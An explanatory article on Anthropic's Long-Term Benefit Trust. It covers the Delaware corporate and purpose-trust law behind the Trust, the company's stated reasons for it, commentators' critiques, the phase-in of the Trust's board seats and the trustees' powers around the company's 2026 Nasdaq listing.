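# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: the reasons the company gave and how they were received

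## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and which rules of company law does it change?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its chatbot Claude. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, seven people founded it in 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. All seven had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to TIME. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and his sister Daniela is the president. Some accounts add an eighth founder, Benjamin Mann. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted that the company's prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder".

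The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body of up to five trustees, with no financial interest in Anthropic, that elects and removes some of the company's directors. When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, because their power over management works through the directors they elect.

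### Who controls an ordinary company

Like most large American companies, Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, and the state's default rules help explain the trust. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. The board normally appoints the chief executive, although the code leaves the exact method to the company's bylaws or the board.

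Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provisions, stockholders elect a company's directors every year. Each share carries one vote unless the company has arranged otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win the seats. Holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can also remove a director at any time, usually without giving a reason, though they generally need one if the directors serve staggered terms.

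Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. Stockholders can sue a director who takes a bribe or approves a merger without reading the terms, but customers, employees and the general public cannot.

Anthropic described these rules in its September 2023 post explaining the trust, and argued that they give directors an incentive to favor stockholders. Only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, and directors are often paid partly in stock. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether directors may put other people's interests first. Anthropic did not take a side, because even if directors were free to consider the public, stockholders could still remove them. It thought this arrangement was a poor fit for a technology that might do great harm to people who had never dealt with the company.

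### What a public benefit corporation permits

Anthropic's first answer was to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding document. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A board that held back a profitable model because it feared the consequences would therefore have strong legal support. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic's prospectus warns prospective investors that the company might delay or abandon opportunities even if doing so reduced near-term stockholder value.

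Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". That is about right in practice, although the statute's wording is stricter and says directors "shall" balance the three interests. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few decisions fail this test, so an informed, disinterested board is equally safe whether it favours profit or caution.

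Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Alone or together, they must hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed, 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public purpose, so a person harmed by Anthropic's products could not sue the board for neglecting it. Israel told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to do so.

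Anthropic's listing therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. The Tech Portal put the company's value at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share, counting shares outstanding. Two percent of that is about $22 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Many more stockholders can now meet the threshold, but only stockholders can sue, and they still have to overcome the lenient test for directors' decisions.

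The public benefit form lets directors do more, but it does not change who can appoint and remove them. Anthropic said it wanted the trust to fill this gap.

### Votes, ownership and classes of stock

A company's charter, also called its certificate of incorporation, is the document it files with the state. Among other things, it sets out the company's classes of stock. Shares in the same class carry the same rights, but different classes can carry quite different rights, so a shareholder's percentage of the votes can differ from their percentage of ownership.

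Suppose a bakery has 100 shares, all of which receive the same dividend. Ninety are Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder holds the other ten, Class B shares with 20 votes each. She owns 10% of the bakery but casts 200 of the 290 votes, or 69%, so under the default rules she elects all five directors. The bakery then issues a single Class C share to a retired judge. This share pays no dividend and has no general vote, but its holder elects three of the directors. The founder still casts 69% of the general votes, but she now elects only two directors.

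Delaware law expressly allows a company's charter to give the holders of any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. Only that class, not the stockholders as a whole, can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Class T stock, which only the trust holds, relies on this provision. Under the charter in force before the listing, the trust was to elect a growing number of directors, rising in stages from one of five seats to three. Under the charter that took effect with the listing, it elects four of seven. At least since the listing, a single Class F share has also given the co-founders' company 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, while the co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

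So the trust changes two of the default rules, those on electing and removing directors, for only part of the board. The board still manages the company and appoints the chief executive. Directors the trust elects owe the same duties as other directors, and stockholders can sue them on the same terms.

Stockholders can amend a charter, so such an arrangement may not be permanent. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* ordinarily requires a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the outstanding stock for an amendment. A class of stock also votes separately on any amendment that would harm its special rights. A charter can require a supermajority, which is any share of the vote above one half, such as two thirds or three quarters. Only a vote of the same size can then remove that requirement. If the bakery's charter allowed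 three quarters of the general vote to cancel the judge's share, the founder would need 218 votes, so she would have to persuade the holders of 18 Class A shares to join her.

Anthropic similarly allowed a large enough supermajority of its stockholders to change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Much of the disagreement about the trust is about this stockholder override.

### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

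The Class T stock is held by a purpose trust, which is an unusual kind of trust. In a typical trust, a parent leaves money with a trustee for the benefit of a child, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. A purpose trust serves a declared aim and has no beneficiary who could sue, so someone else must have the legal power to hold the trustees to account.

Delaware's solution is in title 12, section 3556 of the Delaware Code. A purpose trust is valid so long as its purpose is not impossible to attain, and the trustees may apply its property only to the intended use. The trust's terms can appoint an "enforcer" with the right to hold the trustees to the purpose. If the terms appoint nobody, or the last enforcer steps down, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company and trust disputes, can appoint one. A person with a particular interest in the purpose may usually petition the court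 to do so, but a general public interest is not enough.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust with Anthropic, describe its terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust agreement, which governs the trust internally and is separate from the charter, gives enforcement rights to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trust has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must also combine the pursuit of profit with the mission and the interests of people the company affects. The enforcement arrangement is odd because the parties with a stated right to hold the trustees to their purpose are the company the trustees are supposed to watch and the investors whose influence they are supposed to dilute. The public, for whose benefit the structure exists, has no standing to enforce the purpose of either the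 trust or the company.

### Three ways to read the design

Why would a company give away control of its board, and then let stockholders take it back? Commentators have offered three kinds of answer.

Self-binding means giving up some future freedom so that later temptation or pressure cannot change one's course. On this reading, the founders expected commercial pressure to grow and handed over board seats before it did. Israel's remark to TIME that the company did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model it was unsure of fits this idea well. If the reading is correct, the trust's powers should be hard to undo and should remain largely intact after funding rounds and a stock-market listing, and the trustees should choose directors whom management would not have chosen itself. A case in which the company gave up money because of the trust would also support the reading, but the absence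 of one would prove little, because a constraint that everyone takes seriously may never need to be used.

The investor-reassurance explanation accounts for the trust's limits more than for the trust itself. It holds that the override and similar clauses exist to make the trust acceptable to those who fund the company. Investors had reason to ask for such protection. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three for-profit companies that had ever installed guardians of a mission with power to overrule investors, and described one as a spectacular failure and another as having "already melted down once". If the explanation is right, investors should be able to use the override in practice, and executives should mention it when investors get nervous. There is some support for the explanation in the documents. Morley and colleagues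 wrote that the override "safeguards the interests of stockholders", and the charter amendment that created Class T stock also gave investors a new board seat. This shows that the drafters considered investors' interests, but it is harder to say how much weight they gave them.

Signaling means adopting a burdensome or visible arrangement to make others believe something about one's intentions. The audience here would be staff and recruits who worry about AI risk, and policymakers deciding how far to trust the company. One would expect Anthropic to mention the trust to them often and prominently and, if the signal deserved belief, to publish terms that outsiders could check or accept a burden that an insincere company would avoid. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the pre-listing structure, criticized the company for mostly using the trust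 to argue that it could put safety ahead of profit while leaving the details unpublished.

These readings can all be true at once. A company that must raise billions of dollars can bind itself only as tightly as its investors will tolerate, and a promise that really binds is also the most convincing signal. But particular clauses can favor one reading over another. An override that a handful of investors could trigger would be good evidence that the Trust was meant to reassure investors rather than bind the company, and it would make the signal less convincing to anyone who read the terms.

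### Timeline

- 2021: The founders start Anthropic and include a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", the trust's forerunner, in the documents for the company's Series A funding round.
- 2023: At the close of its Series C round, Anthropic amends its charter to create Class T stock.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its explanation of the trust and names the first five trustees.
- 29 May 2024: Anthropic announces the first director elected by the trust, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent.
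- November 2024: The trust's entitlement is due to reach three of five seats, according to TIME, which had reviewed the company's incorporation documents.
- 14 April 2026: Anthropic announces that the trust has appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the trust now form a majority, in a statement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston.
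- 1 June 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces that it has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a public offering to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq, under a new share structure.

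## What reasons did Anthropic give for the trust in 2023?

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its case for the trust, in a post that mixed an argument from economics with a description of the new structure. Anthropic did not number its steps, but the argument has a fairly clear order:

1. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors. Directors therefore have reason to put stockholders' financial interests first.
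2. Many of the customers, workers and suppliers who deal with a company can bargain for terms that reflect what the deal costs them. The general public has no deal to bargain over, so it cannot charge for the harms it suffers or pay for the benefits it receives.
3. The larger these effects on outsiders, the less one should expect ordinary corporate governance to serve the people who bear them.
4. AI may have unprecedentedly large effects of this kind. They include national security risks, economic disruption and fundamental threats to humanity, along with enormous benefits to safety and health.
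5. Laws and social norms constrain other companies whose activities affect outsiders, but they have not caught up with AI.
6. Public benefit status lets directors weigh the public's interests. It does not make them answer to the public or give them an incentive to weigh those interests well.
7. Some of the directors, and eventually most of them, should therefore answer to a body with no financial stake in the company.

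Economists call costs and benefits that fall on outsiders "externalities". Factory pollution is the textbook example, and Anthropic also cited the risks that banks pose to the financial system and weapons makers pose to national security.

An invented example shows why the size of the harm matters. Suppose that releasing a model would earn Anthropic's stockholders $1 billion but carried a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to people who had never dealt with the company. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the gain, so society would be better off without the release. But stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Fortune (2023), citing TechCrunch, put Anthropic's value at nearly $5 billion in its May 2023 funding round. A 1% chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of about $50 million, which leaves stockholders about $950 million ahead. Lawsuits could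 not make them bear the rest of the damage, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Directors who answered only to stockholders would therefore have good reason to approve the release.

The premise about bargaining somewhat overstates how well the market protects people. Few customers can judge how dangerous an AI model is, and few workers can negotiate over that danger. But if Anthropic was too optimistic here, its case for the trust is stronger, because even more people would need someone on the board to consider their interests.

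The larger gap is between the premises and the conclusion. Someone could accept every premise and conclude instead that governments should regulate AI companies, that a public authority should appoint some directors, or that outsiders should have the right to sue. The premises lead to a private trust only if the question is what a single company can do by itself before the law changes. That makes the trust look like a stopgap, but Anthropic did not suggest that regulation should eventually replace it, and expected the need for such checks to grow as the company matured.

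### The argument before and after the post

Dario Amodei was already using the economic argument in March 2022, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. He called AI an area "more fraught with market externalities" than electric cars or widgets when explaining why Anthropic had become a public benefit corporation. Daniela Amodei said the legal form meant that public benefit would take priority if it ever conflicted with profit, though she added that she was not a lawyer.

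Delaware law only requires directors to balance the two. In its 2023 post, Anthropic more accurately claimed only that the form gave directors "legal latitude", and it gave this weakness as the reason for adding a trust.

Dario Amodei repeated the argument to TIME in May 2024. He said that markets handle many things very well but that AI also brings externalities, and he mentioned models developing autonomy, national security and the possibility that AI might "break or bend the economy". TIME traced this reasoning to the company's founding, when the founders ignored venture capitalists' standard advice to innovate on the product but not on the structure of the business. The three statements over two years agree closely, as one would expect if the founders believed the argument, although a company could also repeat an effective talking point for that long.

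The trust's own history supports the early date. In a footnote to the post, Anthropic said it had written an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its Series A round, an early sale of shares to outside investors. Anthropic (2021) announced the $124 million round on 28 May 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to look for suitable people and to "red-team" the legal structure, which means attacking its own design to find weaknesses. TIME reported that the founders decided to set up a separate body in 2023. The two accounts are consistent if the committee was a draft of the trust.

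In May 2021 Anthropic was a research company a few months old, so the committee is hard to explain as a response to the publicity and very large investments that came two years later. But the company put the committee in its investment documents, so its early backers had agreed to the idea when they bought their shares. From the beginning, the company wanted to protect its mission and needed investors who would accept that protection.

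The company's stated purpose also changed in these years. In the earliest of Anthropic's incorporation documents, from 2021, the purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to a software developer's blog post (Willison, 2026). Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Because the trust shares the company's purpose, the trustees work to the later wording, which suits a body concerned with distant dangers, though the goal is no easier to measure.

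### What Vox reported in July 2023

Anthropic gave the journalist Dylan Matthews an early look at its plan for the trust, which he described in a Vox profile of the company, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, two months before Anthropic's own post. Matthews explained that the trust's special stock could not be sold and paid no dividends, so there was no clear way to profit from holding it. The trustees would receive "modest" pay and no shares.

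He also named all five of the first trustees:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, and a former aide in the Biden White House
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global development group
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center and a former OpenAI scientist
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures, a foundation that supports effective altruist causes

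Accounts differ slightly on who picked the first trustees, but all name people connected with the company. Israel, the general counsel, told Matthews that the board and "some observers" had chosen them. In September Anthropic said the board had chosen them after a year of searching and interviews. TIME later reported that the company's executives had chosen them.

Matthews described the hope behind the trust as a "kill switch" that could prevent dangerous AI. The phrase overstates the trustees' power, because a kill switch stops a machine at once, whereas the trustees can act only through the directors they elect. *Anthropic Observations*, a commentary on the profile, called the trust "a great move" but raised the same problem. It asked how fast the trustees could influence the board if they were unhappy with it, and what would happen if Dario Amodei disagreed with the directors over a system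 that might transform the world.

The commentary also quoted Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who said he was skeptical of corporate governance because "the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours". Clark's remark supports Anthropic's view that ordinary incentives push companies the wrong way. It also casts some doubt on the trust as a solution, since the trust is itself a form of corporate governance.

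### Extreme events and ordinary business

Anthropic's September post described a more limited role for the trust than the talk of a kill switch suggested. Anthropic wrote that for most daily decisions, public benefit and commercial success do not conflict and often help each other. It did not expect the trust to intervene in those decisions or in ordinary commercial strategy. The trust was meant for "extreme events" and other long-range issues.

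Anthropic gave two examples of what the trust could do. It could ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to give those models "nation-state level security", which roughly means protection strong enough to keep out hackers working for a foreign government. Anthropic contrasted this with leaders who put being first to market above all else. In both examples, the trustees influence the people who decide how much time and money to spend on testing and security, rather than doing that work themselves.

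Israel later explained to TIME why those incentives might otherwise be weak. A company gains a clear economic advantage from each extra week it has the best model on the market, but its safety researchers become more confident the longer they can test a model before launch. He said the two are "at least theoretically in tension".

His example also shows how hard it is to separate extreme events from ordinary business. Launching a new model is an ordinary commercial decision for an AI company, but it is also the point at which a dangerous model would reach the public. Anthropic's post mentions the choice "to deploy a particular AI system" as one in which directors should weigh the effects on outsiders. Security spending looks like a routine budget item, yet too little of it could let somebody steal a model. Trustees who stayed out of everything that looked ordinary might miss the most important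 decisions, but looking closely at every launch would involve them in the daily business.

The restriction to extreme events therefore depends on trustees who can recognize an extreme event before it happens. Three years later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Zvi wrote that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he was right, the trust had drifted from the job Anthropic described in 2023, since general governance is much closer to the ordinary business that the trustees were supposed to leave alone.

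### Why the trust started small

Anthropic gave two reasons for letting the trust's share of the board grow over time. One was caution about the design, because nobody had tried this structure before. If the trust could at first elect only one of five directors, a mistake would do limited damage and the company could correct it.

The other reason was Anthropic's hypothesis that a young company often works best with simple governance and few parties to consult, but that checks and balances become more important as it matures, because its effects on society become more profound. This is sensible for most industries. A large chemical company, for example, can poison more rivers than a small one.

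AI fits the pattern less well, because a small company with a very capable model could do great harm. The trust's power therefore needed to grow with the capability of the models. The phase-in depended on money raised as well as time, and companies use money to buy the computing power needed to train more capable models. Fundraising was thus a reasonable, if rough, measure of the danger, although Anthropic did not defend the milestones in this way.

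### An experiment without a stated test

Anthropic called the Long-Term Benefit Trust "an experiment" and said it was not yet ready to offer the trust as an example for others to follow. The company's outside lawyers called it "a kind of modest experiment". Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised Anthropic on the early structure, told TIME that to his knowledge nobody had tried exactly the same thing.

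Anthropic said it included the stockholder override because the trust was experimental. It wanted a structure that would resist attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but it also thought that people rarely get something like this right on the first try.

The experiment is weak as an empirical test. Anthropic wrote that "we are empiricists and want to see how it works", but it did not say what result would count as success or failure, who would judge, or when. The trust's focus on extreme events makes this worse, because it may go for years without facing one. In that time, observers could learn whether the trustees fill vacancies and get along with management, but very little about what they would do in an emergency. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about the company's public benefit mission shortly before the listing.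 She told Boston 25 News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the "real test" would come when public benefit became costly.

Anthropic's modesty about the trust's design was also hard to reconcile with how the company used the trust. AI Lab Watch complained, with some justification, that Anthropic mostly cited it as evidence of good priorities. In 2026, when announcing that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined the trust, Anthropic described it as a body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". This is a claim about what the trust achieves, and the company had not published a test that would support it.

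In April 2026, when the trust appointed the director who gave its appointees a board majority, Anthropic described the trust's purpose in softer terms, as keeping governance in "a responsible balance between financial success" and the public mission. A trust that keeps such a balance must sometimes side with the stockholders, not only hold the company to its mission. The 2023 post supports this description.

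### The lawyers' account and the need to make money

In October 2023 Morley and colleagues published their own explanation of the trust, which they had helped to design. They began with the founders' "deep commitment" to social good and then argued, much as Anthropic had, that AI may soon become immensely powerful and that the laws and norms restraining other powerful technologies do not yet restrain the companies developing it. They were Anthropic's outside counsel, so they were well placed to know what the founders had told them but were not independent witnesses to the founders' motives.

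The lawyers emphasized business more than the post did. They wrote that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and in selling its products. The company therefore wanted a structure that would commit it to safety and still allow profits for investors.

Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, explained this premise to Vox. Safety research depends on experiments with "frontier" models, the most advanced that exist, and a research group may have to build such models to get access to them. Building them is very expensive. Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safety practices, and it thought only a commercially successful company could start one.

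Matthews remarked that it could look "more than a little self-serving" to claim that safety research requires billions of dollars. *Anthropic Observations* objected more precisely that the premise holds only if useful safety work requires the most advanced models of the day, and if those models resemble the dangerous models of the future closely enough for the lessons to carry over. If today's models are too unlike future ones, building them speeds up the technology without making it much safer. Anthropic would presumably answer that nobody knows in advance which lessons will carry over, so it makes sense to keep building and studying models.

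This dispute matters for the trust because accepting the premise makes a trustee's job harder. If the trustees think a launch should wait six months, management can reply that the delay would reduce revenue, which would lead to weaker models, and therefore to worse safety research and less influence over competitors. That might be correct, but management could make the same argument against almost any request for caution, and even a trustee with no financial stake in the company could find it persuasive.

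Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit research group, described the same pressure to TIME. He said Anthropic's "overwhelming priority" was to keep up at the frontier, and a board short of cash might conclude that it had to accept unwelcome terms from a large technology company. The directors could do this in good conscience, believing that a compromised Anthropic was better for the world than a bankrupt one. Removing the trustees' financial interest removes the temptation to get rich, but the company still needs capital, which its founders regarded as necessary for the mission.

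### Does answering to trustees mean answering to the public?

Holding people accountable requires a way to make them explain themselves and a way to impose consequences. The trustees can remove the directors they elect, so they can hold those directors accountable. The public has no way to make the trustees explain themselves or face consequences, because it does not choose them and cannot dismiss them.

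Anthropic wrote that most directors would eventually be accountable "to the Trust as well as to stockholders", but it did not say that they would be accountable to the public. One of its complaints about the public benefit form was that directors are not "directly accountable to other stakeholders", and the trust does not fix that. It replaces some of the people who have a financial interest with people who have none, in the hope that the replacements will consider everyone else's interests.

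A trustee who owns no shares has no financial reason to support a reckless launch, but also none to stop one. The motive to stop it has to come from conscience, reputation and the legal purpose of the trust. Because that purpose includes the stockholders' financial interests, the trustees' role is closer to weighing competing interests than to advocating for the public.

Morley and colleagues listed several ways to hold the trustees to account. Trustees serve only one-year terms so that their fellow trustees must frequently reconsider them. They choose their own successors but must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments, though Israel told Vox that executives had no veto. Each of these checks belongs to the trustees, the company or its investors, as do the right to enforce the trust's purpose and the stockholder override.

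Morley and his fellow lawyers compare the way the trustees choose their successors to the way a nonprofit hospital's directors choose theirs. The comparison is fair but limited, because American states also have attorneys general who supervise charities and can sue their boards on the public's behalf. They mention no public official with a similar role in Anthropic's trust.

A related problem is that the first trustees, as Matthews observed, seemed to come disproportionately from one social movement, effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. People who have thought about unusual dangers for years are a natural choice if the trustees' job is to understand those dangers and take them seriously, but a small group with similar views is a poor sample of the general public if the job is to represent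 it. Anthropic's argument depends on the trustees doing both jobs, yet the company described its search in terms of character and knowledge of AI, which suggests that it cared more about expertise.

TIME doubted that the trust would change the directors' incentives much, since those it elects owe stockholders the same duties as the rest of the board and would "in practice face similar incentives". This is a little overstated. Two directors with identical legal duties can still behave differently if one needs the trustees' support to keep the seat and the other needs the investors'. The legal test for balancing decisions is lenient enough to leave plenty of room for such differences. But TIME's point does show that the effect depends entirely on the trustees being willing to use, or at least threaten to use, their power of removal.

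Colson, who had a more basic objection, thought Anthropic had done a good job on its structure and preferred it to OpenAI's, but he called such structures "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern the development of AI with general human-level abilities. On this view, even excellent trustees would be the wrong people to decide, because nobody outside the company had given them the authority. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors whom TIME quoted, made the practical argument that self-regulation without outside oversight would be unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives". Anthropic's post doesn't really answer the objection about authority. Anthropic can answer the practical one only in part, by pointing out that binding rules did not yet exist and that a company with a trust was probably safer in the meantime than one without.

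### The audiences and motives that the post leaves out

In its September 2023 post, Anthropic described the general public as the intended beneficiary, assured investors that their views would still have a place on the board, and said it was not yet ready to encourage other companies to imitate the trust. It also thanked the lawyers and scholars who had tested the design.

Anthropic did not say that it wanted to attract staff, raise money or influence lawmakers. It mentioned regulation only to say that it had fallen behind. It mentioned fundraising as one of the triggers for the phase-in and as a source of money for research, but not as a reason for having a trust. These omissions are weak evidence either way, since a company with such motives would have little reason to advertise them in a post about its public mission.

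The founders were more open about such reasons in conversation. In the 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, Dario Amodei said that the most important thing about a legal structure might be that it is "a way to explain your intention" to investors, employees and the outside world, and he used the word "signal". He was talking about the public benefit form, not the trust, but he clearly saw corporate structure as a way to communicate well before Anthropic published its case for the trust.

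Daniela Amodei linked Anthropic's structure to its investors more directly. A couple of weeks before the company closed a $450 million funding round, she told Vox that Anthropic might not be right for investors who cared only about returns, and that it was open about this when raising money. In *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI*, a Stanford eCorner recording from February 2024, an audience member asked her what Anthropic owed its investors while it pursued safe AI. She spoke mostly about the legal protection that the public benefit form provides, then mentioned the trust and the company's published policy on dangerous models.

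On 25 September 2023, six days after the post, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic said in its own announcement of the deal that its governance would stay the same and that the trust would continue to guide the company. Vox had reported in July that Anthropic planned to unveil the structure that fall, and the committee behind it dated from 2021. The timing therefore proves little about whether Anthropic published the post to prepare for the deal, or about why the trust exists.

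## How does the trust's power to appoint directors work?

From the Series C funding round in May 2023 until the stock-market listing, the trust's power came from its Class T stock. Only the trustees could vote to fill the trust's seats on the five-member board or to remove those directors without cause. The listing added new classes of stock alongside the trust's, including the founders' supervoting share that The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* described.

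Much of what outsiders know about the details comes from *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post by the writer behind the AI Lab Watch essay. The writer had obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and thought its protections were consistent with Anthropic "actually trying to give the Trust some effective independence", but admitted to lacking the background to spot a well-hidden loophole.

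One reader of the post suggested a possible loophole in Anthropic's voting agreement, a contract about how stockholders will vote. The reader noticed that the agreement might be able to cover the Class T shares. If it did, and if it let somebody else direct the trust's votes, the trust would be independent in name only. The reader did not know whether the agreement did either.

### From one seat to three

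The trust began with the right to elect one director. Anthropic promised that it would elect a majority within four years, and the charter set a "Final Phase-In Date" for the third seat. According to the definition quoted in the comments under *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, this was the earlier of:

- the close of business on 24 May 2027
- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had achieved $6 billion in "Total Funds Raised"

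The fixed date was a backstop, so the trust would have gained its third seat four years after the Series C round even if investors had lost interest in Anthropic. Faster fundraising could only give the trust that seat sooner.

TIME reported in May 2024 that the trust would be entitled to two seats that July and three that November, because Anthropic had already passed the funding milestones. Counting back eight months from November puts the board's determination in March 2024.

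The fundraising record fits that date. The same comments list $124 million raised in 2021, $580 million in 2022, $550 million from two deals in 2023, and $1.25 billion from Amazon in September 2023, or about $2.5 billion in all. That leaves out most of Google's money. TIME put Google and Amazon's combined investment at some $6 billion, $4 billion of it from Amazon, so Google had invested about $2 billion. That brings the total before March 2024 to roughly $4.5 billion, and Amazon's further $2.75 billion that month took the total past $7 billion. These sums are rough, and the charter may not count every investment in full, but Amazon's second payment very likely triggered the final step, two and a half years before the backstop.

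The board made the determination that started the eight-month clock, and the trust had not appointed any of the directors serving in March 2024. Directors who wanted to restrain the trust could have tried to delay the determination, though only until 2027. The board seems to have made the determination in the same month the money arrived, which is modest evidence that it took the commitment seriously.

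The trust has not always filled a seat as soon as it gained the right to. It had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024. The trust's appointees did not form a majority of the board until April 2026, about 17 months after it gained the right to appoint one.

### The other two seats

After the phase-in, the charter left one seat to the "Electing Preferred Holders" and one to the holders of voting common stock. Start-up investors usually buy preferred stock, and common stock usually belongs to founders and employees. The preferred holders' seat was almost certainly the one Anthropic created when the Series C round closed, for a director elected by investors in that round and later ones.

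An investors' director with one vote in five could argue with the trust's three directors but not outvote them. A later change to the charter made this director more important. Under the March 2025 version, some board decisions could require the approval of either the investors' director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. Three directors out of five make up only 60%, so on those decisions the trust's directors would need one more vote, from either the investors' director or the fifth board member. The charter left the list of decisions to a separate agreement with investors, so the clause might cover a few financial matters or something much more important.

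The March 2025 charter also gave the chief executive, if he was a director, a second vote to break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest. Five directors who all vote yes or no cannot tie, but four can. Suppose the trust had filled only two of its three seats, and its two directors wanted to postpone a product that the chief executive and the investors' director wanted to launch. The chief executive would then break the tie. By leaving a seat empty, the trust could therefore lose one vote and give the chief executive an extra one.

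### Notice of major decisions

The Class T stock also entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions. Morley and colleagues described these as key actions that might materially affect the company's business or organization.

The most specific of these rules took effect in July 2024, the same month the trust became entitled to its second seat. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required the company to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the total votes.

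The right to notice gives the trustees no veto, but in those five days they could question management, take legal advice, talk to the directors they had elected, or replace those directors if they already had other candidates in mind. The buyer would not acquire the trust's seats, because only the holder of Class T stock could fill them. But it would gain a large say over the other seats and be much closer to the supermajority needed to override the trust.

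The post's author would have preferred a threshold of 2% of the votes to one of 50%, but did not know how much trouble the lower figure would cause. At 2%, a company raising billions of dollars would have had to notify the trustees of almost every significant sale of voting stock and then wait five days, which seems a fairly small burden. At 50%, a buyer could take 49% of the votes in one deal without triggering this notice.

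These rights were aimed at changes to the company itself, such as a sale or reorganization. Launching a model is ordinary business for Anthropic, so the charter probably did not require the company to warn the trustees about a launch.

### How trustees get and keep their places

After the company picked the first trustees, the sitting trustees elected new ones for one-year terms. They had to consult the directors and the chief executive but did not need their approval. The short terms may give management more influence than they seem to. If the duty to consult also covers reappointments, the chief executive can comment every year on the people who oversee him. He cannot dismiss them, but a trustee who challenged him would know that the people deciding on reappointment would hear the chief executive's opinion.

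Before the trust elected anyone, it consulted directors whom the founders and investors had chosen. Once it had filled three seats, most of the directors it consulted were its own appointees. This protects the trust from outside pressure, but a mistaken view shared by the trustees could persist for years, because the same small group would have chosen both the trustees and most of the directors they consult.

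The trust also has an administrative trustee, a trust institution based in Delaware. Morley and colleagues explained that the trustee's narrow powers are meant to keep the trust under Delaware law and within the reach of Delaware's courts. This matters because a trust without beneficiaries depends on the state's purpose trust statute, which a court elsewhere might not apply.

### What the trustees can find out

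The trustees have a separate agreement with Anthropic that gives them access to its information and resources. They can ask for anything "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues gave two examples of reasons for which the company may refuse:

- to protect confidential customer information
- to avoid clearly unreasonable expense or effort that manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust

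They introduced these as examples, so the agreement may allow other grounds as well.

The trustees' right to information looks strong for the most important requests, such as one for the results of safety tests on an unreleased model. Anthropic would struggle to call that request unreasonable, and the results need not contain any customer data. It could more easily refuse a request for customers' conversations that showed how people were misusing a model. Anthropic could also object that a new set of tests would cost too much, but it would have to show that the cost was clearly out of proportion, which would be hard if the tests were meant to find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

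The right to request information is limited because the trustees have to know what to ask for. It does not help much if a laboratory finds a worrying result and tells nobody outside the company. Access to resources could partly make up for this. Trustees with full-time jobs elsewhere are unlikely to read hundreds of pages of test results, but they could ask the company for staff time or help from outside experts.

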